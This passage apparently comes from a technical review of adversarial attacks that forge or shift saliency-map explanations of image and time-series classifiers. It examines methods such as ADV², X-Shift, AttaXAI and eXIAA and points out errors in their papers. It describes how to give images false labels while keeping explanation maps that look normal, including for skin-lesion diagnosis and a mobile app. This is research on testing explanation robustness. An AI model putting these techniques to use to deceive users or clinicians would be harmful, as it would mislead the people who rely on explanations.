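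On ImageNet, with VGG-16 and k = 1,000, Ajalloeian needed to change an average of 506 of the 50,176 pixels to attack gradient maps and 423 to attack integrated gradients. Afterwards, about 2% of the original top 1,000 pixels were still in the top 1,000 for gradient maps, and about 6% for integrated gradients. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 2%, so the overlap for gradient maps was close to chance. The network still correctly labeled 97% of the images after the attack on gradient maps and 95% after the attack on integrated gradients. With a simpler attack that could change up to 1,000 pixels, these figures were 99% and 100%.

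The perturbation is sparse, but the attack sets no limit on how far a single pixel may change, and Ajalloeian acknowledges that viewers can see some of the altered pixels. Images with visible changes fail the third of the 2019 conditions. Limiting the change per pixel would help, but the attack would then have to change more pixels.

### X-Shift: a word in place of a region

Babadi and Karimipour's own attack, X-Shift, is the attack on CLIP's patch-word similarity maps from the previous section, with "ground" as the target word for a picture that CLIP labels "bench". The loss has four terms:

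- The explanation term raises the similarity to the target word for the K patches that score highest, and lowers it for all the others.
- The prediction term is the negative logarithm of the original label's probability.
- The patch term penalises every patch that does not match the target word better than every other label by a margin m. If a patch has a similarity of 0.28 to "bench" and 0.22 to "ground", and m is 0.05, the penalty is 0.11.
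- The entropy term should concentrate the map on a few patches.

In X-Shift, the attacker specifies a word, and no region appears in the loss, although Babadi and Karimipour write that the method redirects the map toward regions the attacker specifies. The explanation term favours the patches that already resemble the word most. The patch term partly counteracts the explanation term, because it pushes every patch toward the target word, including those whose similarity the explanation term lowers.

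The printed method also contains two sign errors. The entropy term is the negative of the entropy, so minimising it spreads the map out. Each step of the printed algorithm adds the gradient of the loss to the image, which increases the loss the attack is supposed to reduce. The code may well be correct, but an attack built from the printed algorithm would tend to change the label.

Babadi and Karimipour call the attack grey-box, and their introduction states that it needs no access to the network's parameters or architecture. However, their threat model gives the attacker gradients, which they justify by noting that CLIP's weights are public. This report counts an attack that differentiates through a network with known weights as white-box, even if the attacker doesn't know the training data.

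### Results on three datasets

Babadi and Karimipour tested three versions of CLIP, each with a name that ends in its patch width in pixels. Overlap again compares the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, and the third column converts it into the approximate share of patches that stayed among the highest-scoring.

| Dataset and model | Overlap | Top patches unchanged | Cosine similarity of whole-image embeddings | Largest change in any probability |
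|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.487 | 65% | 0.805 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 0.450 | 62% | 0.807 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | 0.551 | 71% | 0.948 | 0.000 |
| Flickr30k, ViT-B/16 | 0.841 | 91% | 0.935 | 0.000 |
| Flickr30k, ViT-B/32 | 0.867 | 93% | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| Flickr30k, ViT-L/14 | 0.727 | 84% | 0.933 | 0.000 |
| MS-COCO, ViT-B/16 | 0.611 | 76% | 0.977 | 0.000 |
| MS-COCO, ViT-B/32 | 0.556 | 71% | 0.953 | 0.000 |
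| MS-COCO, ViT-L/14 | 0.583 | 74% | 0.962 | 0.000 |

The measured probabilities barely change under X-Shift, but they also barely change when an attack changes the label. Babadi and Karimipour ran eight ordinary adversarial attacks, and the label changed in all of them while no probability moved by more than 0.0061. In five of the eight, the largest change was smaller than the 0.004 measured for X-Shift on ImageNet with two of the models.

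The likely cause is a missing scale factor. CLIP normally multiplies its cosine similarities by about 100 before the softmax, but the formula for the prediction term omits this step. If the top label out of 80 has a similarity of 0.30 and the others each have 0.20, the top label's probability is 99.6% with the factor and 1.4% without it. The lower figure is barely above the 1.25% that each label would get if all were equal, so no realistic attack could change it much. The share of images that keep their label would be more informative, but Babadi and Karimipour do not report it for the three datasets.

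### Displacement and arrival

A low overlap means that the highlight has left its old place, but it does not show where the highlight went. If the attacker wanted the top patches to move from a bench to the ground and they moved to the sky instead, the overlap would be zero even though the attack had failed. Something similar may have happened in the paper's illustration, where the attacker's word is "ground" but Babadi and Karimipour describe the attention as moving to regions such as the wall.

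Distance from the original map is a reasonable measure for an untargeted attack such as *eXIAA*, or for the sparse attack, which only has to hide something. X-Shift is meant to move the highlighted area to a chosen target, so it needs a different measure. The obvious choice is S_A before and after the attack, with A covering whatever the target word refers to. MS-COCO includes annotations of the objects in its images, so Babadi and Karimipour could have used one of those objects as the target. Their closest measurement is the average similarity to the target word after the attack, about 0.24, but they don't report the clean image's value for comparison.

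The overlap may also not describe the map a user would look at. The paper's appendix defines it on the similarity map for "a target concept". If this means the target word, the overlap compares the "ground" maps from before and after the attack, but a user who wonders why CLIP answered "bench" would look at the "bench" map. The explanation term strengthens the patches that already score highest for "ground", so the overlap could then stay at 1 even if the term succeeded completely.

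This might explain the odd earlier result that the map moved more without the explanation term than with the full loss, contrary to Babadi and Karimipour's own reading. They also say that removing the prediction term raised the largest probability change ninefold, from 0.00006 to 0.00054, but the higher figure comes from the variant that kept that term.

This comparison of loss terms is weak evidence in either direction, though. The overlaps for the three variants are exactly 42/58, 44/56 and 45/55, which are the values for 42, 44 and 45 shared patches out of 50. They therefore probably come from a single image, on which the variants differed by one to three patches.

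Overlap needs a comparison with random noise even when it is used only to measure displacement. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 levels, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. Counting top pixels treats a highlight that moves by one pixel as lost, so they also measured how far the map's centre of mass moved, and found that this agreed best with what people see. CLIP's patches are much coarser than pixels and should be less sensitive to noise, but Babadi and Karimipour do not report how much noise alone would change their maps.

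### Transfer between CLIP models

The same gap affects the transfer experiment, in which Babadi and Karimipour altered images to attack one version of CLIP and then computed the maps of all three. These are the overlaps:

| Model used to build the attack | Map of ViT-B/16 | Map of ViT-B/32 | Map of ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.441 | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.632 |
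| ViT-L/14 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.471 |

Images built to attack ViT-B/32 changed ViT-B/16's map almost as much as ViT-B/32's, while those built to attack ViT-L/14 had little effect on the other two models. This difference suggests that the choice of source model matters, but some of the change might occur with any perturbation of the same size. The order of the patches stayed largely the same. The rank correlation between the clean and altered maps, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.77 to 0.84 on the attacked model and 0.87 to 0.99 on the others. An attacker without access to the exact model can therefore probably disturb its map, but the experiment did not measure whether the highlight reached the chosen concept.

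### Comparison with attacks on the label

Standard attacks on the prediction moved the maps further than X-Shift did in every case Babadi and Karimipour compared, although they conclude that such attacks can't reproduce the shift in the explanation. The standard attacks were the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step, and projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps within a limit. On ViT-L/14, the standard attacks reduced the overlap to between 0.15 and 0.20, and X-Shift reduced it to 0.23. On ViT-B/32, the figures were 0.06 to 0.38 for the standard attacks and 0.50 for X-Shift.

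The standard attacks also changed the label every time, and they could change each pixel by up to 128 levels, compared with 4 for X-Shift. The comparison does show that X-Shift can move a map while keeping the label, under a far tighter limit. But the overlaps again match exact fractions, which suggests one image per model, and the unequal limits make it impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the loss. A fairer test would give the standard attacks the same limit of 4 levels and include random noise of that size as a control.

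## Choosing the explanation and the label together

The saliency map of an ordinary adversarial example often looks wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a dog "goose" and the map highlights a patch of grass, a user who checks the map may become suspicious. An attacker who wants a false label therefore also needs a map that makes the label look like a normal decision. The usual choice is the photograph's original map, which highlights the dog.

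Zhang and colleagues built such an attack, called ADV², in 2018 and published it in 2020. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked the map alone in 2019.

### A loss with two targets

ADV² looks for the image that minimises

−log p_t(x_adv) + λ ‖h(x_adv) − h^t‖²,

where p_t is the probability of the false class t that the attacker has chosen. No pixel value may change by more than ε, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.031, or about 8 levels out of 255. Each step moves every value by one level in the direction that lowers the loss.

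The prediction term is 4.6 when the false class has a probability of 1%, and it falls to zero as the probability approaches 100%. The map term sums over all 50,176 pixels, so a typical error of 0.1 per pixel gives a sum of about 500. For gradient maps, λ is 0.007, which reduces this to 3.5, similar in size to the prediction term.

Using both terms from the start was inefficient, so Zhang and colleagues first run an ordinary attack on the label, for example for 400 steps, and then add the map term. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), a paper on testing explanation methods, accordingly splits ADV² into two steps. It first changes the label, then pulls the map back to the original while keeping the false label. The second step is ordinary targeted manipulation, except that it starts from an image with a false label.

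### Adapting the attack to four explanation methods

For gradient maps, Zhang and colleagues smooth the slope of ReLU so that the map term has a usable gradient. They also had to stop the network from becoming too confident in the false class. Once that class reaches a probability of 1, the prediction term has no gradient, and they found that the search then stalls. This also affects their gradient map, which is the derivative of a probability, because a probability stuck at 1 barely changes when any pixel changes. They therefore aim for a probability drawn at random from 95% to 100%, and narrow that range to 99% to 100% during the search.

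A class activation map (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, changes continuously with the image, as Grad-CAM does on a ResNet, so gradient descent works without such repairs.

RTS is a second neural network that predicts a saliency map in a single pass. Its training favours a small, smooth mask that covers enough of the image for the classifier to recognise the class and leaves too little outside for the classifier to do so. After training, RTS no longer uses the classifier, so the attacker has to deceive two networks with one perturbation. Using only the mask in the loss often failed, so Zhang and colleagues added a term that brings the output of the encoder, the part of RTS that extracts features from the image, closer to what it should be for the false class.

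MASK is the hardest of the four to attack because its map is the result of a search. For each image, MASK searches for the smallest area whose replacement with noise makes the class probability drop sharply. (In the paper's text, a mask value of 1 marks a replaced pixel, but the formula only makes sense if 1 marks a pixel that stays.) The attacker has no formula for the map to differentiate, and finding exactly how one small change to the image affects the map would require a new search.

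This makes the attack two nested optimisations. The inner one finds the mask for the current image, and the outer one changes the image so that the inner one ends at the target. Zhang and colleagues approximate this by alternating between the two:

1. Improve the current mask by a few steps of gradient descent, with the image held fixed.
2. Work out where a few more steps would take the mask.
3. Change the image so that the false class becomes more probable and this predicted mask comes closer to the target.

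The estimated mask gradually drifts from the one MASK would return, so every 50 rounds the attack replaces it with the result of a full MASK search.

### Results on ImageNet

For each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. They tried to give each photograph a randomly chosen false label while keeping its saliency map the same as before the attack. The attack produced the chosen label for 96% to 100% of the images, with an average confidence of at least 98%. An ordinary attack on the label alone produced the chosen label for 100%.

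The maps stayed much closer to the originals than under the ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues applied a threshold to each map to get a highlighted area, then measured overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. On ResNet-50, the overlap was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 under the ordinary attack. If the two areas are equally large, an overlap of 0.65 means they share 79% of their pixels, and 0.21 means they share 35%. The average overlap exceeded 0.5 for all four methods and was lowest for gradient maps.

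They report the labels and the maps separately, so we can't tell how many images met both goals. An average overlap of 0.65 could come from maps that are all fairly close to the target, or from a majority that are near-perfect and a minority that would raise suspicion.

A variant of the attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. It also kept the maps closer to the originals than the corresponding attack on the label alone did, but MASK resisted it better than the other three methods. The ranking of explanation methods by robustness therefore depends on the kind of perturbation.

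### Skin lesions

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases. The classifier had placed second in a 2018 competition, with a weighted accuracy of 82%. The attacked images' maps had an overlap of more than 0.62 with the original maps for every explanation method. For class activation maps, the average difference per pixel from the original was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary attack.

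This is more worrying than a dog labelled "goose", because a doctor can't tell at a glance that the label is wrong. A map centred on the lesion would look reasonable for any of the seven diseases. But the paper gives no success rate for the labels in this test, and the researchers, rather than dermatologists, judged that the maps looked the same.

### Aiming at a foreign map

An image's original map is an easier target than a different map. The unaltered image already produces the original map for the true label, and changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels preserves most of the picture's content. The network may also rely on the same object for the false label, in which case the map needs little correction.

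Zhang and colleagues tested foreign targets to find out whether an attacker can set the label and the map independently. In one test, the target map was 1 inside a randomly placed rectangle or circle and 0 outside. The attack still produced the chosen false label for 99% to 100% of the images. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the maps on ResNet-50.

| Explanation method | Original map after ordinary attack | Original map after ADV² | Random shape after ADV² |
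|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

When the target was the random shape, the maps for three of the four methods ended up further from the shape than from the original map. The exception was CAM, whose maps matched the shape very well and moved 0.50 away from the original. The gradient result is the least convincing. Those maps were 0.10 from the shape and 0.16 from the original map, but the paper does not give the distance between the shape and the original map, so it is hard to tell how much of the way to the shape they moved.

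The other test used the map of a photograph from a third class as the target. For example, a picture of a dog might receive the label "goose" and the map of a teapot photograph. The success rate was 100% for all four methods, and the maps resembled their targets by both distance and overlap. This test is the closest counterpart to the 2019 experiment with borrowed maps, and it supports the claim that an attacker can choose the label and the map separately. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the attacker can choose the map arbitrarily, which the results don't support because the targets were solid shapes and natural maps.

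### Why both goals are compatible

Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to a gap between the classifier and its explanation. Each explanation method captures only one aspect of the network's behavior. A gradient map shows how the output responds to tiny changes, CAM shows activations in one late layer, MASK shows what happens when parts of the image disappear, and RTS shows what a separate network has learned to predict. To keep a map looking normal, the attacker only has to keep that one aspect normal, which leaves many ways to change the label.

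If this is right, an image that produces a misleading map with one explanation method should often fail to do so with another. They tested this on ResNet-50 by attacking one method and then computing the maps of all four. The entries are again average differences from the original map.

| Map computed | Gradient attacked | CAM attacked | MASK attacked | RTS attacked | Only the label attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
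| Gradient map | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM map | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK map | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS map | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Off the diagonal, where images made to deceive one explanation method are tested on another, most maps are about as far from normal as after an attack that ignores the map. Images made to deceive CAM transfer best, and they reduced the difference in the RTS map from 0.22 to 0.13. The 0.74 for images made to deceive MASK is strange, because it is more than three times the difference that the ordinary attack causes, and the paper doesn't explain it. Because transfer is weak, showing users several kinds of map might help reveal an attack, although an attacker who knows which ones are shown could add them all to the loss.

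Zhang and colleagues also argue that for some explanation methods, the goals of choosing the label and choosing the map conflict. Under the sum rule for integrated gradients, an attack that raises a class's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 must change the map for that class by at least 0.9 in total. They prove a similar inequality using the original image as the baseline, and suggest that this kind of conflict explains why gradient maps had the lowest overlap.

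The argument is weaker when there are many classes, because the user normally sees the map of the winning class. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 before the attack and "goose" 0.99 after it, and gives each class about 0.001 on the baseline. The dog map and the goose map each add up to 0.989, so the sum rule doesn't require them to differ. A simpler reason for the low overlap is that gradient maps change a lot under almost any perturbation, including random noise.

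### One perturbation for a whole class

ADV² computes a new perturbation for every image. *SingleADV* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) computes one perturbation for a whole class of objects, such as all dogs, so that the network labels them "goose" but still produces normal maps. Its loss averages the same two terms as ADV² over many dog photographs. Two matching terms reward correct labels and unchanged maps for photographs of other things, because the attack would be easier to notice if the network labeled everything "goose".

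The perturbation was computed from up to 1,300 training images per class and tested on 50 new ones. The tests covered three pairs of classes (panda to cat, dog to goose, cup to wolf), four networks, and three explanation methods (CAM, gradient maps and MASK). No pixel value could change by more than 7 levels. On average, the networks gave 74% of the test images the false label, with about 78% confidence.

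The perturbation was less selective than intended, because it also led the networks to misclassify 33% of the images from other classes. An earlier universal attack that ignores the maps had a rate of 36%, which is only slightly higher. A user would notice if a third of other images came back with wrong labels, though Abdukhamidov and colleagues call this impact limited. Some of these errors may be ordinary ones, since the four networks misclassify 22% to 29% of ImageNet images without an attack. It isn't clear from the paper whether the test excluded images the networks already got wrong.

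SingleADV's stated target is again each image's original map. The resulting maps came reasonably close to it for CAM and gradient maps, with an overlap above 0.60 on all four networks. The overlap was lower for MASK, which Abdukhamidov and colleagues attribute to the method's sensitivity to small amounts of noise.

They also attacked a scene-recognition app from Google Play without access to its network. They had the app label ImageNet photographs, trained their own networks to imitate its answers, and used those networks to compute the perturbation. It changed the app's label for about 30% or 50% of 30 test images, depending on the imitating network. The app shows no saliency maps, so this experiment tested only the labels. In a separate experiment that replaced the app with a ResNet-50, the perturbation succeeded for about 60% of the images, and the CAM overlap was again above 0.60.

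*Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) attempts the same combination and claims to be the first to do so, although SingleADV was published a few months earlier.

### Vision transformers

*Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* extends the idea to vision transformers with an attack called AdViT. It reports that every attack succeeded, with a confidence of up to 98% when the attacker had full access to the network and up to 76% without it, and that the maps remained accurate.

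In A-SAGE, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Zheng and colleagues instead want a map that differs from the original and seems to justify the wrong label. Their loss has three parts. The classification part lowers the score of the true class without targeting a particular false one. The attention part spreads the network's attention as evenly as possible over the image. The relevance part, which uses a version of LRP for transformers, lowers the average relevance of the patches that originally mattered most and raises that of all the others.

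None of these parts contains a target map, although the abstract describes steering the explanation toward "a desired target". Moving relevance from the object to anywhere in the background lowers the loss. The printed algorithm also computes the relevance map for the true class throughout. A user who sees the label "eggnog" on a picture of an espresso would look at the map for "eggnog", which the loss influences only indirectly.

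Zheng and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 levels. Attack images computed on one transformer, CaiT-S, fooled another, ViT-B, in 79.4% of cases and the convolutional network ResNet-50 in 49.7%. Attacking the explanation also helped the attack on the label. In a comparison using another source network, the average success rate on other transformers was 76% when the attack used only its classification part and 83% when it used all three parts.

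The cosine similarity between the LRP maps before and after the attack was close to 0, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The maps therefore changed almost completely, but cosine similarity doesn't measure whether the new maps are convincing. The evidence for that consists of pictures, such as the espresso, where the highlight moves to the froth. But the froth may be what makes the network answer "eggnog", in which case the map accurately explains a wrong answer. A-SAGE shows that the map changes along with the label, but not that an attacker can choose what the map becomes.

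### Heart traces and other time series

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-part loss to time series, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). For this data, a saliency map scores each moment of each channel. The paper's attack, TSEF, aims for a randomly chosen false label and a map concentrated on a given stretch of the signal.

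The TSEF paper argues that small changes spread over the whole signal also spread out the relevance in the saliency map. It proves that, under certain assumptions, one step of an ordinary attack on the label raises the total relevance outside the target stretch in proportion to the number of points there. TSEF therefore restricts where the signal changes. It first looks for short, connected stretches whose removal would most help produce both the chosen label and the chosen explanation. It then splits those stretches into frequencies, strengthens some and weakens others, and reconstructs the signal. No point may change by more than 10% of the signal's range.

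The experiments used six datasets and three explanation methods, namely integrated gradients and two methods designed for time series, TimeX and TimeX++. Wang and colleagues measured how well the map's highest scores matched the target stretch, with 1 for a perfect match. They also adapted ADV² to time series for comparison. These are the results for TimeX++ on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Attack | Chosen label reached | Match with target stretch |
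|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | Label only | 84.6% | 0.258 |
| | ADV² | 79.5% | 0.617 |
| | TSEF | 84.8% | 0.845 |
| ECG | Label only | 94.6% | 0.639 |
| | ADV² | 93.5% | 0.705 |
| | TSEF | 95.1% | 0.713 |
| Epilepsy (brain waves) | Label only | 19.1% | 0.658 |
| | ADV² | 19.0% | 0.837 |
| | TSEF | 19.9% | 0.912 |

TSEF clearly beats ADV² on LowVar, but its advantage on the ECGs is tiny. On the epilepsy data, no attack changed the label of more than a fifth of the signals. The high match there is weak evidence of successful forging, because the averages appear to include the signals whose label didn't change, and keeping a normal map is easy for those.

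TSEF states a target for the explanation, but always takes it from the signal being attacked. For LowVar and the ECGs, the target is the stretch that determines the true class, and for the epilepsy data it is the top 10% of the signal's original map. The maps largely match the target on LowVar, but random noise alone, which changed almost no labels, gave a match of 0.786 there, so the attack mostly kept the highlight where it already was.

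The forged maps also transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues computed the perturbation on a classifier with TimeX++ and tested it on a separately trained classifier with TimeX. The match on LowVar was 0.361, compared with 0.751 for a direct attack. The second classifier still gave the chosen label in 67% of cases, so the false label transferred much better than the map meant to conceal it.

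## What the attacker must know about the system

The 2019 attack requires the network's weights, the explanation method with its settings, and the way the system rescales an image before classifying it. An attacker with all of this can search for a suitable image on a private copy of the system, so the owner sees only the finished image. Without the weights, the attacker has to learn about the network by sending it images, and how much the attacker learns depends on what the system returns.

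| What the attacker has | How the attacker decides what to change | Images sent to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and explanation method | Computes the slope of the loss | Only the finished one |
| Output and map for every image sent | Compares the losses of many noisy copies | Tens of thousands |
| Output only | Computes maps on a replacement network and checks outputs on the real one | Depends on how good the replacement is |
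| No responses at all | Relies on the replacement network for both | Only the finished one |

### Searching with noisy copies

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues built AttaXAI for an attacker who sees the output and saliency map for each submitted image but nothing inside the network. They describe it as the first black-box attack on gradient-based explanations of image classifiers, and credit Kuppa and Le-Khac with an earlier black-box attack on tabular data. Its loss has the same two terms as the 2019 attack's. The attacker submits one photograph once to get the target map, then alters another so that its map resembles the target.

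1. Set x_adv = x.
2. Make n noisy copies z₁, …, z_n of x_adv by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
3. Submit each copy and record the output and the map.
4. Compute the loss L(z_k) of each copy.
5. Estimate the slope of the loss as (1/n) Σ_k L(z_k) (z_k − x_adv)/σ².
6. Multiply the estimate by the learning rate and subtract it from x_adv. Adjust σ by a similar rule.
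7. Lower the learning rate by 0.1% and repeat from step 2 until the query budget runs out.

In step 5, noise patterns that led to a high loss get a large weight, so step 6 moves the image away from them. (The printed algorithm adds the estimate instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss. Since the paper sets out to minimise the loss, this is presumably a slip.)

This search doesn't need softplus. In the two-pixel network from earlier, the image (0.51, 0.50) has the map (1, 0) and the attacker wants (0, 1). Suppose one noisy copy is (0.52, 0.49) and another is (0.50, 0.51). The first copy still has the map (1, 0), so its map term is 2. The second has the map the attacker wants, so its map term is 0 and it gets no weight. The attacker therefore moves the image against the first copy's noise, darkening the first pixel and brightening the second.

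With σ = 0.01, about 24% of the copies fall on the right side of the kink, and the average map term has a slope of about 44 in x₁ − x₂, compared with 57 for softplus with β = 100. The noise therefore smooths the loss much as softplus does, but on the original network.

An attacker with the weights can compute the exact slope, but one without them must estimate it, which takes many queries. Measuring the effect of each colour value separately would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step on an ImageNet picture. Random noise gives a usable estimate with fewer queries, but a poor one. With 50 noisy copies per round, only about 0.03% of the squared length of a typical step lies along the true slope, and the rest is random.

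### Results by query budget

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues attacked VGG16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and VGG16 and the compact network MobileNet on CIFAR-100. For each network, they drew 100 random pairs of images and used 50,000 queries per image to attack gradient maps, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. The attacks did not change any labels. The table gives the mean errors after 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

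| Network and dataset | Map error | Image error | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 to 0.033 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ (as printed) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.010 to 0.034 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 to 0.034 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

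The image error of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Inception-v3 is almost certainly a misprint for 3.3 × 10⁻². The error was 0.027 after 40,000 queries, the same as for VGG16 on ImageNet, and the last 10,000 queries can't have returned the image almost exactly to the original. The table marks the lowest value in each row as the best, so a reader could take the misprint as evidence of an invisible attack.

The paper doesn't state whether its maps are normalised to sum to one, which matters for judging the map errors, but they probably are. Errors between normalised maps shrink with the square of the number of pixels, so they should be roughly 2,400 times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. For VGG16 they are about 1,000 times smaller, which is reasonably close, and there is no obvious reason for errors between raw maps to differ by so much. The weights in the loss also suit normalised maps.

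If so, the final error of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for VGG16 on ImageNet is twice 1/d², and the typical pixel differs from its target by 1.4 times the average relevance. Two unrelated maps that each spread their relevance evenly over half the pixels would have the same error, so the mean error doesn't establish that the maps reached their targets.

Guided backpropagation accounts for much of that mean. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues report that its error on VGG16 was about ten times larger than that of the other methods, which was on the order of 10⁻¹⁰. If the table weights the five methods equally, the other four would average about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the 2019 experiment, the error fell from roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ during the search. That comparison suggests that the black-box attack achieved a good part of the same reduction with those four methods. The pictures in the black-box paper show convincing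 matches, but they are selected examples, and the paper's table does not include the error for the unaltered images as a baseline.

More queries might not help much. Many runs stopped improving after about 25,000 queries. CIFAR-100 images have only 3,072 colour values, so 50,000 queries can explore changes to them much more thoroughly than changes to larger images. Even so, the map error for VGG16 fell by only a quarter between 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

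### How visible the changes are

The map error fell by a quarter to a third, but the image error more than tripled. The paper doesn't give the pixel scale for these errors, so it's unclear whether a viewer would notice the change.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.033 means that each value typically changes by 0.18, or 46 levels out of 255, which anyone would see as heavy grain. But software usually subtracts the average colour from an image and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225 before passing it to an ImageNet classifier. If the error was measured on that scale, the typical change is about 10 levels, which would probably show only in smooth areas. This reading fits better with the paper's description of the images as virtually identical. The paper's first version called the manipulation "imperceptible to the human eye", while the journal version makes the safer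 claim that it is "usually unnoticeable".

Much of this change probably doesn't help the attack. Five times as many queries would multiply the image error by up to 25 if every step went in the same direction, and by up to 5 if the steps went in random directions. It actually grew about 3.3-fold, with steps that shrank over time, which looks more like a random walk. The image error was also nearly identical across networks and datasets, as expected if it depended mainly on the size and number of the steps. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and fewer copies per round, which allow more steps, altered the image more. Spreading the noise more evenly made no difference. They also tried adding the image error to the loss, but this did not improve the results.

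One remedy is to search over fewer numbers. Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, lay semi-transparent coloured circles over the image and adjust them with an evolutionary search. If seven numbers describe each circle (two for position, one for radius, three for colour and one for transparency), 100 circles take 700 numbers instead of 150,528.

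Williams and colleagues argue that attacks on single pixels need many queries and struggle with coarse maps such as those from Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. They report that their attack outperforms earlier ones on both medical and natural images. A circle could plausibly move a coarse highlight, but it is poorly suited to changing the fine detail of a gradient map.

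### Which explanation methods resisted

Gradient maps had the lowest error on all four networks, tied with guided backpropagation on Inception-v3. Guided backpropagation had the highest error on MobileNet and VGG16, tied with DeepLIFT for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. On Inception-v3, LRP, gradient × input and DeepLIFT had the highest error.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues conclude that gradient maps are the least robust method and guided backpropagation the most robust, but their results for Inception-v3 contradict the claim about guided backpropagation. The ranking also relies on MSE, which favours methods with diffuse maps. If guided backpropagation concentrated its relevance on a tenth of the pixels and the other methods spread theirs over half, that difference alone could account for most of the tenfold gap on VGG16.

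They add that guided backpropagation maps are the least risky to show users. That would be poor advice even if the ranking were right, because the maps depend so little on the network's weights that they may not show why the network gave its answer.

### eXIAA: one step, no target

*eXIAA*, from November 2025, avoids the long search by borrowing features from another image. Its attacker also sees only predictions and maps.

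1. Submit the original image, say a dog, and note the class with the second-highest probability, say "cat".
2. From a collection of cat images, choose the one that the network labels "cat" with the highest confidence.
3. Compute the map of that image and select the colour values with the highest positive scores.
4. At those positions, replace each value x of the dog image by (1 − α)x + αx̄, where x̄ is the value in the cat image.

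With α = 0.06, a value of 100 in the dog image and 200 in the cat image becomes 106. The attack takes a single step because the attacker never checks how the dog's map responded. Choosing the cat image still takes one query per candidate, but the attacker can reuse those answers for other images.

The experiments used ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and covered gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference images. For comparison, *eXIAA* also tests random noise. It measures the change in a map as the sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of the original map's absolute scores. The table gives the results for α = 0.06, with the figure for noise in brackets.

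| Network | Explanation method | Map change, 1% of positive features | Map change, 20% of positive features | Change in confidence at 20%, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradient | 34% (30%) | 69% (58%) | 3.3 (1.3) |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 22% (25%) | 72% (63%) | 3.2 (1.3) |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 18% (22%) | 67% (58%) | 3.2 (1.3) |
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient | 37% (17%) | 85% (49%) | 2.1 (0.7) |
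| ViT-B/16 | Integrated gradients | 24% (8%) | 77% (33%) | 3.5 (0.7) |
| ViT-B/16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 45% (22%) | 129% (69%) | 3.3 (0.7) |

On the transformer, the borrowed features clearly change the maps more than noise does. On ResNet-18 their advantage is small, and with 1% of the features, noise changes two of the three kinds of map more. The comparison also slightly favors the attack, because at equal α the noise alters the image less. On ResNet-18, noise at α = 0.12 changes all three maps more than the attack does at α = 0.06, and it changes the confidence less. A comparison at equal SSIM would settle whether that stronger noise is easier to see than the blended cat.

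Because *eXIAA* is untargeted, the attacker chooses neither where the new highlight appears nor what shape it has. The dog's map may take on the shape of the cat's, since the borrowed pixels are the ones that mattered most for "cat". The paper doesn't measure this, though correlating the new map with the cat's would have been an easy test.

The percentages can't supply that missing information, because a map that kept its pattern but doubled in strength would count as a 100% change, and so would a map that went blank.

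### Which kinds of access are realistic

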